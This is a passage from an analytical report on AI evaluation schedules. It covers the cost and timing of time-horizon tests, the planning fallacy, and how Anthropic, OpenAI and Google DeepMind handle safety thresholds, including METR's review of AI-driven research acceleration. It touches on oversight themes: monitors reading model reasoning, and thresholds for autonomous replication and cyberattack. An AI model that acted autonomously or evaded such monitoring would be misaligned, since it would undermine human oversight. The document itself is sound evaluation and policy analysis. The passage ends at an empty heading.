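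The same thing happened to a test of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. This matters for safety because people who monitor models rely partly on reading that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to saturating the tasks, so the researchers could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

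### The cost of running longer tests

Even when the tasks already exist, longer ones cost more to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, projected this cost and simulated what happens when a tester can't afford all of it. He projected the success curves from METR's first time-horizon study forward in three-month steps from 2025 to 2030, assuming that horizons double about every seven months. He then compared the cost of each model run with the time the task took a person. After adjusting for failed runs, which are usually cheaper, he found that doubling the human time roughly doubled the cost.

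Bova defines a gold-standard evaluation as one whose tasks run from those the model should pass 90% of the time to those it should pass only 10% of the time. If the tester picks *r* tasks for each doubling in length, and *S* and *L* are the shortest and longest lengths in seconds, Bova's formula for the total cost simplifies to

*C* = (*r* / ln 2) × (*L* − *S*)

where the unit is the cost of a one-second task. With *β* at 1, the tasks would run from a ninth of the model's horizon to nine times the horizon. For a 40-hour model, that means 4.4 to 360 hours. For a 226-hour model, it means 25 to 2,034 hours, and the longest task would take a person about a year of full-time work. The running cost rises in step with the horizon, so over a nine-month build it would go up by the same factor of 5.7.

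About 90% of that cost comes from tasks longer than the model's horizon. Testers need these tasks to show what a model can't do, but are likely to drop them first if they are short of money.

Bova simulated that kind of cut and compared two ways of detecting when a model had crossed a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. One was METR's curve fitting, and the other was a percentage score that gave harder tasks more weight. Both worked with a nearly full budget. With less money, detection using the weighted score came late and became increasingly likely to fail altogether, while METR's method showed no such delay.

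That is a good argument for recording how hard each task is instead of just counting passes, but it probably makes METR's method look better than it is. Bova gave all the simulated models curves of the same steepness, although he had found that the steepness of real models' curves varied quite a lot. A fitted curve can safely fill in for missing hard tasks only if its shape is known. METR used this method to get its range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

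The simulation also covers only the cost of running models, not the cost of writing the tasks and timing people on them. Models are also improving faster than Bova assumed. A horizon that started at one hour in March 2025 and doubled every seven months would reach the 291-hour threshold at the end of 2029. One that started at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months would reach it around the end of September 2027.

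### Whether benchmarks overstate what models can do

All of this could matter less if high scores on these tests are a poor guide to performance in real work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that they are in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

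Part of that gap arises because METR's task times are for a newcomer to the project, who may take 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. If OpenAI's researchers were estimating how long they would need themselves, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. That is still a real difference, and METR doesn't deny it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

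Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the underlying figures. From March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those two groups gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

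Two groups of tasks are weak evidence for a whole curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the calculation suggests that Naam could be right that reliability is improving slowly, even while the length of task that agents complete half the time is growing fast.

If Naam is right, the harm that a threshold is meant to catch is further away, and policymakers have longer to prepare. A constant 33-fold gap would give them about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, and a widening gap would give them more. With a five-month doubling time, growth during a nine-month build would also be lower, at 3.5 times instead of 5.7.

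METR's previous suite was too easy for the best models whether or not its tasks resembled real work, and a company can't show that its model lacks an ability by using a test the model passes. If the tasks are unrealistic, that is another reason to replace them. More realistic replacements would be harder to make, because messy work often has no answer that a program can check. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks involving judgement are much harder to study, and especially to quantify.

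Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responds to the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that METR's tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%, and that the graph covers only software work. He is right about the headroom at 80%. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and METR's suite had many more tasks for measuring a horizon of that length than for measuring the longer 50% horizon.

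But the extra headroom doesn't last long. With *β* at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so demanding 80% success would keep a suite useful for two more doublings, or about seven months. Demanding 95% instead would add about 15 months. Very high reliability is also difficult to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

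How much reliability matters depends on the threat. A company that wants to replace an engineer needs an agent that rarely fails, and Marcus is right that METR's main graph doesn't show one. But an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with one success in ten, so a 50% success rate is too high a threshold for this kind of risk. The 10% horizon is nine times the 50% horizon, so a suite meant to rule out such an attack becomes too easy about three doublings earlier than METR's main graph would suggest.

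### Chan's forecast for mid-2027

In early 2026, Lawrence Chan predicted that if progress continued at the same pace, by the middle of 2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models. Anthropic had already resorted to surveying its own researchers when Opus 4.6 outgrew the company's tests of automated research. Chan also warned that models may saturate a new benchmark before it is finished.

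For automatically scored tests of software and hacking, Chan looks likely to be right. At METR's latest growth rate, the leading model's time horizon would be about 154 hours in June 2027. To show that a model had at most a 10% chance of completing a task, testers would then need tasks that take nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Models had already solved AISI's hardest cyber range more than half a year before that date. Even at the slower growth rate in OpenAI's internal data, most of today's tests of this kind would be too easy, because leading models already pass them.

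The forecast is less certain for tests of judgement, because no model has yet designed an evaluation that METR would use. Some of these tests may well remain useful past the middle of 2027. But a model that designs poor evaluations could still be good at breaking into networks, so each test helps only with risks that depend on the ability it measures. For METR's test, the main such risk is the automation of AI research, because choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

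## Estimating a realistic schedule and budget

Suppose a regulator wants a new suite of tests for automated AI research, the risk domain with the most public prices. A reasonable size would be the one in Lawrence Chan's estimate, which has 50 tasks that would each take a skilled person 32 hours. Chan estimates that timing two people on each task would take 3,200 hours in total.

The least certain figure is how long the tasks take to write. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, has 175 tasks, which took twenty people over two months and about 3,000 hours, or about 17 hours per task. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, needed at least 1,000 hours for 130 tasks and their graders, or about 8 hours per task. A 32-hour task is much bigger, so the schedule below allows 40 hours to write each one in the low case and 80 in the high case.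 METR's old bounty would have paid $9,600 for a task of this length, enough for 64 hours of work at $150 an hour.

The amount of repair work is also hard to predict. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in banking, consulting and law, experts redid 96 tasks that other people had written and found a minor problem in 10% of them. METR removed or changed nearly a third of the tasks in its first suite. The low and high cases use those two rates.

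All labour costs $150 an hour, METR's old rate for experienced developers. Management, offices and the computers that host the tasks would cost extra.

| Stage | Working hours | Calendar weeks | Cost | Must wait for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and task designs | 480–960 | **4–8** | $72,000–144,000 | Funding, experts' time | Assumption: three full-time staff |
| Writing tasks and scoring | 2,000–4,000 | **10–20** | $300,000–600,000 | Task designs | Assumption: 40–80 hours per task, five full-time staff |
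| Checks and pilots | 400–1,600 | **2–8** | $60,000–240,000 | Written tasks | Assumption: 8-hour shortened pilots or 32-hour full ones, ten people at half time |
| Recruiting people for timing | 160–320 | 4–8 | $24,000–48,000 | Task designs | Assumption |
| Timing people | 3,200–6,400 | **8–16** | $480,000–960,000 | Piloted tasks, recruits | Chan's hours; assumption: 20 people at half time, and half of attempts fail in the high case |
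| Repairs and repeat timings | 100–1,700 | **1–6** | $15,000–255,000 | Faults found during timing | Fault rates from *APEX-Agents* and METR; assumption: 20–40 hours per repair, and half of repaired tasks timed again in the high case |
| Running the test on one model | 120–240 | **1–2** | $33,000–86,000 | Repaired tasks, access to the model | Weeks from METR; assumption: three staff, and 300 runs at $50–168 each |
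| Interpreting and reporting | 240–480 | **3–6** | $36,000–72,000 | Final scores | Low case from AISI's 18 days for Zero Energy; assumption: the rest |
| Total | 6,700–15,700 | 29–66 | $1.0–2.4 million | | |

The weeks in bold make up the longest chain of dependent stages, which takes nearly 7 months in the low case and 15 in the high case. Recruitment can happen while other staff write and check the tasks. In the low case it could start eight weeks late without delaying anything, so speeding it up wouldn't bring the finish date forward. A week lost at any other stage delays the result by a week.

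Running the test accounts for only 3% to 4% of the cost. Adding interpretation and reporting brings that to about 7%, somewhat less than the one tenth in Apollo's illustration. Timing how long people take to do the tasks has overtaken creating the tasks as the biggest expense. David Rein told AXRP this would happen once tasks grew long enough.

The budget also assumes that a program can score the answers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports that the scoring guides for its 20 research papers were the slowest part to build. Each took multiple weeks and the help of one of the paper's original authors. An expert then needed tens of hours to grade one attempt to reproduce a paper. At 20 hours each, grading the 300 runs in the schedule would take 6,000 hours, almost as much as all the work in the low case. A model could grade them for about $66 each, or $19,800 in total, but Starace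 and colleagues had to build a second test to check how well its grades matched those of experts.

A biology trial needs different approvals and staff. Hong and colleagues report that the Cambridge trial's ethics board had to approve every change to the protocol, and its advisory board had to authorise publication. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who worked on the trial, argues that the main barrier to more trials is finding excellent staff, especially to run operations. The version published by METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading written biology test and $2.9 million for another.

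### The planning fallacy

The low case describes a project in which little goes wrong, and people often mistake such a plan for a forecast. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this mistake the planning fallacy and argued that forecasters concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took. They leave out each possible delay because it seems unlikely, although the chance of at least one delay may be high. If each of the seven stages on the longest chain has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all seven will is only 21% (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

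Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for delays rarely fixes an underestimate, because the new estimate stays too close to the first one. Their paper had little direct evidence about schedules. They mentioned the habits of scientists and writers, and an earlier study of engineers who underestimated how long power-station repairs would take. They also said that nobody had systematically evaluated their proposed corrections.

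Better evidence came later from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. They had also predicted how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

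The students' estimates were still informative, because those who predicted a longer time usually took longer. In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told people to connect past experiences with their predictions. People who predicted someone else's finishing time tended to overestimate it, which is a good reason to ask an outsider to check a team's schedule.

A firm deadline can hide an unrealistic schedule. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. An evaluation team can probably meet a fixed date too, but the easiest way to do so is to cut pilots, timings or repairs. The test will still produce a score, and people outside the team may not notice what is missing.

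### Forecasting from similar projects

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) developed Kahneman and Tversky's advice into a practical method called reference-class forecasting. The planner chooses similar past projects, finds how widely their results varied, and uses that range to forecast the new one.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the idea with a story from Kahneman, who worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams all along but hadn't used that knowledge in the first estimate.

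The statistical evidence comes from transport projects, where costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The forecasts hadn't become more accurate in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that bad data can't explain this, since it would cause errors in both directions and forecasters would gradually correct them. He blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved.

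Using data on 172 road projects, Flyvbjerg calculated that planners should add 15% to a budget if they accept an even chance of overspending, and 32% if they want that chance to be only one in five. These figures don't measure delays. For IT projects, which are closer to AI evaluations, he could give only a range of 10% to 200%, without saying which values were most likely. Adding that to the $1 million low case gives a budget of $1.1 million to $3 million.

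The method also works best when the forecasters want to be accurate. An evaluator bidding for a contract, or a ministry defending its own deadline, may prefer an early date. Flyvbjerg thinks such cases call for independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts.

### Why evaluations in particular run late

People outside the field mostly see evaluations being run. Zero Energy made the news because a model beat it in hours. The results page for a new model usually shows a score and perhaps a price.

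Many faults in a test only appear when someone uses it, and by then the schedule may leave no time for repairs. In the Cambridge trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed other pass marks besides the one for pipetting. They lowered the pass mark for the amount of DNA before anyone submitted a sample, because the purification kits couldn't produce the original quantity. After the laboratory work ended, but before the researchers knew which group each participant was in, they cut a third pass mark to a fifth of its original level. The changes were sensible, but pilot tests had not revealed the need for them in time.

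A test that takes longer to build also has to be harder, because models improve in the meantime. If a team had started the 32-hour suite in March 2026, soon after Chan made his estimate, it would finish in late September in the low case and in June 2027 in the high case. At METR's latest growth rate, and with *β* at 1, the leading model would pass about 46% of the tasks at the earlier date and about 83% at the later one. The nine-month delay would therefore remove most of the test's value to the regulator.

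Experts sometimes overestimate how long work will take. In *APEX-Agents*, they predicted that the 96 sample tasks would take 1.70 hours on average, but the people who attempted them needed only 1.37. Like the observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiment, the experts were predicting how long the work would take someone else.

### Past evaluations as a reference class

Some teams have built tests quickly. In *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), an automated system took one week and $1.34 in model fees to build a safety test for models that handle images. Other models generated the images and questions, so nobody had to pay for human annotation. The $1.34 doesn't include the cost of creating the system.

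For *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a model wrote 40 tasks for testing AI personal assistants. Each task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to write. A program could verify every result, so people reviewed only the quality of the tasks. The tested models needed 3 to 15 minutes per task. *STAGE-Claw* describes the set as a pilot that doesn't cover everything such an assistant might do.

*EvalBuilder* (2026) gives AI agents 16 hours to build a 50-task test that reproduces models' scores on an existing one. The agents receive those scores for some of the models, along with examples of the original tasks. This could make an established test cheaper to run, but somebody has to build the original first.

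These teams could work fast because they didn't need to write a new threat model with scarce experts or measure how long people take to complete long tasks. Their methods may well speed up parts of a larger project, but their total times are a poor guide to how long the suite in the schedule will take.

The slower projects are more comparable. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, mentions that METR was already building longer tasks. METR published results from its new suite in November 2026, so the work may have taken a year or more, longer than the nine months used in the race calculation.

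| Evaluation | What the team built or ran | Time | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | One cyber range | 5 months to build | — |
| BBQ | Questions on social bias | 6 months | About 2 person-years |
| METR's November 2026 suite | Longer software tasks and tasks of judgement | Probably a year or more, including results | — |
| *TheAgentCompany* | 175 office tasks | Over 2 months | About 3,000 hours |
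| *Mind2Web 2* | 130 web-search tasks | — | At least 1,000 hours |
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | 4,157 multiple-choice questions | — | Over $200,000 |
| Cambridge trial, by Hong and colleagues | Laboratory trial with 153 people | Nearly 8 months from first session to paper | $1.9 million |
| *STAGE-Claw* | 40 assistant tasks | 1–2 hours per task | $35–40 per task |
| *Automated Safety Benchmarking* | Questions about images | 1 week | $1.34 in model fees |

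In the worked schedule, everything before the first run takes 25 weeks in the low case and 58 in the high case. The low case is close to the five months for Zero Energy and the six for BBQ. The high case is slightly longer than METR's year, and may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every stage goes badly. But the table includes only finished projects, so it would have left out the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

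The funder Open Philanthropy expected similar figures in a call for evaluation projects that was open until April 2025. It planned grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years.

Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves a team's estimate towards the average for similar projects. The less accurately such estimates have predicted past results, the further it moves. The three projects here, at five, six and 12 months, average 7.7 months. If a team promises a suite in three months and its estimates deserve about half the weight, the corrected forecast is 5.3 months. Three projects are far too few for a reliable average, but the calculation gives a regulator a reason to question the three-month promise.

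### How little evidence there is about late evaluations

None of the evaluations in the table has a public planned finish date to compare with the actual one. The Cambridge trial comes closest because its researchers published much of their plan. They apparently kept to their schedule. Their big mistake was in predicting how many participants would succeed.

The other documented forecasting errors in the field are good evidence that experts underestimate how soon models will outgrow a test, but they don't show that anyone underestimated how long a test would take to build, either. AISI expected Zero Energy to outlast 2026, and Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of time horizons soon looked too low to her.

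The claim that people underestimate how long evaluations take to build is still an inference from Apollo's experience, the repairs that popular tests needed after publication, and research into theses and transport projects. This evidence makes it likely that most schedules are too short, but it can't show by how much. Evaluators could improve the evidence with little effort by recording a planned completion date at the start of each project and publishing it with the results, including for projects they abandon.

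### Questions for anyone who promises an evaluation by a date

- Does the date refer to a finished test, the first scores, or a conclusion that someone can act on? In the worked schedule, the first and last of these are four to eight weeks apart.
- How long did your last few evaluations take from start to finish, how long had you expected them to take, and how many did you abandon?
- Which stages are complete, and has anyone outside the team attempted the tasks?
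- Which specialists, reviewers and approvals does the project depend on, and have they committed to dates?
- How many weeks have you set aside for repairs after people start using the test?
- How capable do you expect the leading model to be on the delivery date, and which tasks will it still fail?
- Which scores would lead to which decisions, and who has agreed to that?
- If the work runs late, will you move the date or drop part of the test? If you would drop something, ask which conclusions the remaining tasks could still support.

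## Company safety policies that depend on unfinished tests

In the worked schedule, a new test suite takes 7 to 15 months to build. A company that releases models every few months will therefore often have a new model before the test for it is ready, even if its safety policy calls for a decision. The company can apply stronger safeguards as a precaution, rely on its staff's judgement, postpone the decision or change the policy. Anthropic has done all four since 2023 and has publicly explained many of its reasons.

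### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic was supposed to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, included protection against people with modest resources seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

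Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed Anthropic to pause training or releasing a model for as long as it couldn't apply the safeguards the model needed.

By May 2024, Anthropic was using two kinds of warning line. A "red line" was an ability too dangerous for the current safeguards, and a "yellow line" was an easier test that a model should pass well before it reached the red line. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause until it had either strengthened its safeguards or built new tests showing the model was still below the red line. If Anthropic couldn't show that, it had to act as if the model had the dangerous ability.

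These rules put the burden of proof on the company. But building a new test is a realistic way to end a pause only if the company can do it quickly. A company with a harder test nearly finished might resume within weeks, while one that had to start from a threat model could stay paused for a year as its competitors released better models.

### Unfinished thresholds in 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic said it was still revising its threat models and yellow lines, and expected the exact thresholds to change at the next update. It was also still working out which abilities would be too dangerous even with ASL-3 safeguards. The experts it consulted disagreed about which risks to prioritise, even in relatively established fields such as biological and chemical weapons.

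Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude 3 Opus included its teams' guesses about how the model would do after three more months of work on elicitation, with no additional pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). The teams gave it a 30% chance of crossing the yellow line for acting and spreading on its own, a 30% chance of crossing at least one yellow line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of crossing the one for cyberattacks. If those chances were independent, the model would have had about a 53% chance of crossing at least one yellow line (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.53).

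Anthropic's policy didn't require a pause based on a forecast. The yellow lines already included a safety margin, and pausing early would have disrupted other projects. That was probably a reasonable decision for Claude 3 Opus, which was weak by today's standards. But a 53% chance would have been a strong reason to start building harder tests immediately. One of the forecasters warned against putting much confidence in the estimates, partly because the yellow lines themselves might change.

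At that time Anthropic tested for these dangers whenever a model had used four times as much computing power as the last one tested, and retested its best model every three months. The website AI Productivity reports that Anthropic's review of the policy's first year found that some evaluations were three days late and that the rules on documentation were unclear. Anthropic said these problems had posed minimal risk.

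In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. That reason is sensible given how long good tests take to build, but a longer interval also lets a model improve more between tests. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons would more than triple in six months. A new model trained with much more computing power would still trigger a test sooner.

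### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that safety testers had found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make a virus like COVID with the model's help, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

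The main new protection was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later said that the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. That makes the precaution easy to defend, because leaving out the safeguards could have been far worse if Opus 4 was dangerous than wasting some money and probably blocking some innocent questions if it was harmless.

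But taking precautions doesn't establish how dangerous the model is. Anthropic describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about the risk made that case much weaker.

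A company can also only apply safeguards that exist. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Obsolete asked about this in 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. These were broad descriptions and lacked the detailed warning tests that the original promise covered. The main version history on Anthropic's website didn't explicitly mention the promise's removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

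The revisions also added requirements. In March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said it would need new protections for a model that could help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons. It would also need them for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development too much.

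### Asking 16 researchers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic had ruled out ASL-4 abilities in earlier models with automated tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of those tests. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its own researchers on whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said it couldn't, and Anthropic did not give the model an ASL-4 rating.

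The researchers surveyed knew the job and used the model, and they could consider things that a program can't easily score, such as whether Claude chose sensible experiments. The survey was also far quicker than building a new test suite. But it covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company that wanted to release the model. METR's first productivity trial had also found that experienced developers badly misjudged how much AI affected their own speed.

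In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about using the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the survey's framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

Besides the public report, METR had a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its updated review. METR also notes there that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

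METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace any of the 16 researchers might still double each one's output, so all 16 could correctly answer "no" to the question they were asked while the company's research accelerated dangerously.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

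Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a risk report that explains how its models' abilities, the threat models and its safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions. A risk report can combine weak evidence from several sources, which is useful when no single test for a risk is decisive. However, this approach leaves much more room for argument about whether the evidence is good enough.

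Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: evaluation science couldn't give definitive answers about the thresholds, governments had been slow to act and had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels without help. For the third reason, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

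Better tests would have solved only the first of these problems, so slow test development explains only part of why the old policy failed. Even if a perfect test had shown in February that Opus 4.6 needed protection from the most capable states, Anthropic could not have provided it. The company would have had to pause, possibly for a very long time, or break its promise.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models, and will instead release them when it finds its own arguments reasonable. In a follow-up post, thezvi calls the new version a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

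### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good example of postponing a decision while restricting the model. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model on 7 August 2026, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold.

Those 25 days were enough because OpenAI already had most of its tests. A company that had to build a biology trial from scratch would need a much longer pause. The Critical threshold also describes something testers can observe fairly directly, such as a model finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. It is much harder to tell whether a model has doubled the speed of a company's research.

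OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December, are outside evidence that both Astra models can attack a hardened network when given only a broad goal, though the tests don't cover well-defended real systems. The results came three months after OpenAI rated the first model, so OpenAI had to base that rating on its own tests, but they do make the rating more credible.

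Google DeepMind's framework, first published in May 2024, relies on tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a "critical capability level." In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattack. The company concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

How much time an early warning gives a company to prepare depends on how fast models are improving. If an alert goes off when a model's time horizon is half the dangerous length, the company would have about 3.6 months at METR's latest growth rate. That might be enough to strengthen an existing safeguard, but it is about half the time needed to build a new test suite in the worked schedule's low case.

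### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests of automated research were again becoming less useful as they started to saturate.

Meanwhile, METR was trying to measure the acceleration from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an inquiry that ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work. That is roughly 1,100 hours, compared with at least 6,700 for the test suite in the worked schedule. The 1,100 hours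 exclude the time of Anthropic's staff, including two researchers who met METR frequently, collected data and helped with the analysis.

METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and it held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff didn't test the unreleased models themselves and hadn't asked to.

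METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The other figures METR examined vary widely.

| Measure | Estimated speed-up | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | The public can't see most of the best evidence |
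| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| Index results with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models |
| Staff polls about their own work | About 12 times | Informal Slack votes on personal speed |

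The difference between the polls and the other estimates is another reason to be careful with staff surveys. The results differ partly because the polls measured something else. A researcher may set up an experiment 12 times as fast but still wait just as long for the training run to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence for this reason, and because people had put little effort into their answers.

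METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed, mostly by assisting researchers. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, just below the factor of two in Anthropic's August report. If progress is three times as fast, the figure is 2.6. So even with 11 weeks of unusually deep access, METR couldn't establish whether AI's effect at Anthropic was above or below a factor of two.

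The inquiry only partly replaced benchmarks, since the main evidence METR could publish was an index built from them. Its advantage was that METR could compare the index with computing budgets, interviews and internal forecasts. That may be the best approach available once individual tests have become too easy for models. But each new inquiry would need the company's permission and weeks of work by people who understand the data.

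Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

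That second reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone trying to speed it up. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, which METR acknowledged was far from ideal. OpenAI's terms for Apollo's assessment are a little different: OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

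METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, Brinsa reports. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

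In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after that date. Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi. She said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already appeared to have been crossed.

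McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy. Anthropic was postponing its public answer, as OpenAI had done in August. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra until it knew more, but Anthropic's researchers were already using the models in question.

### Flexible rules or weaker commitments

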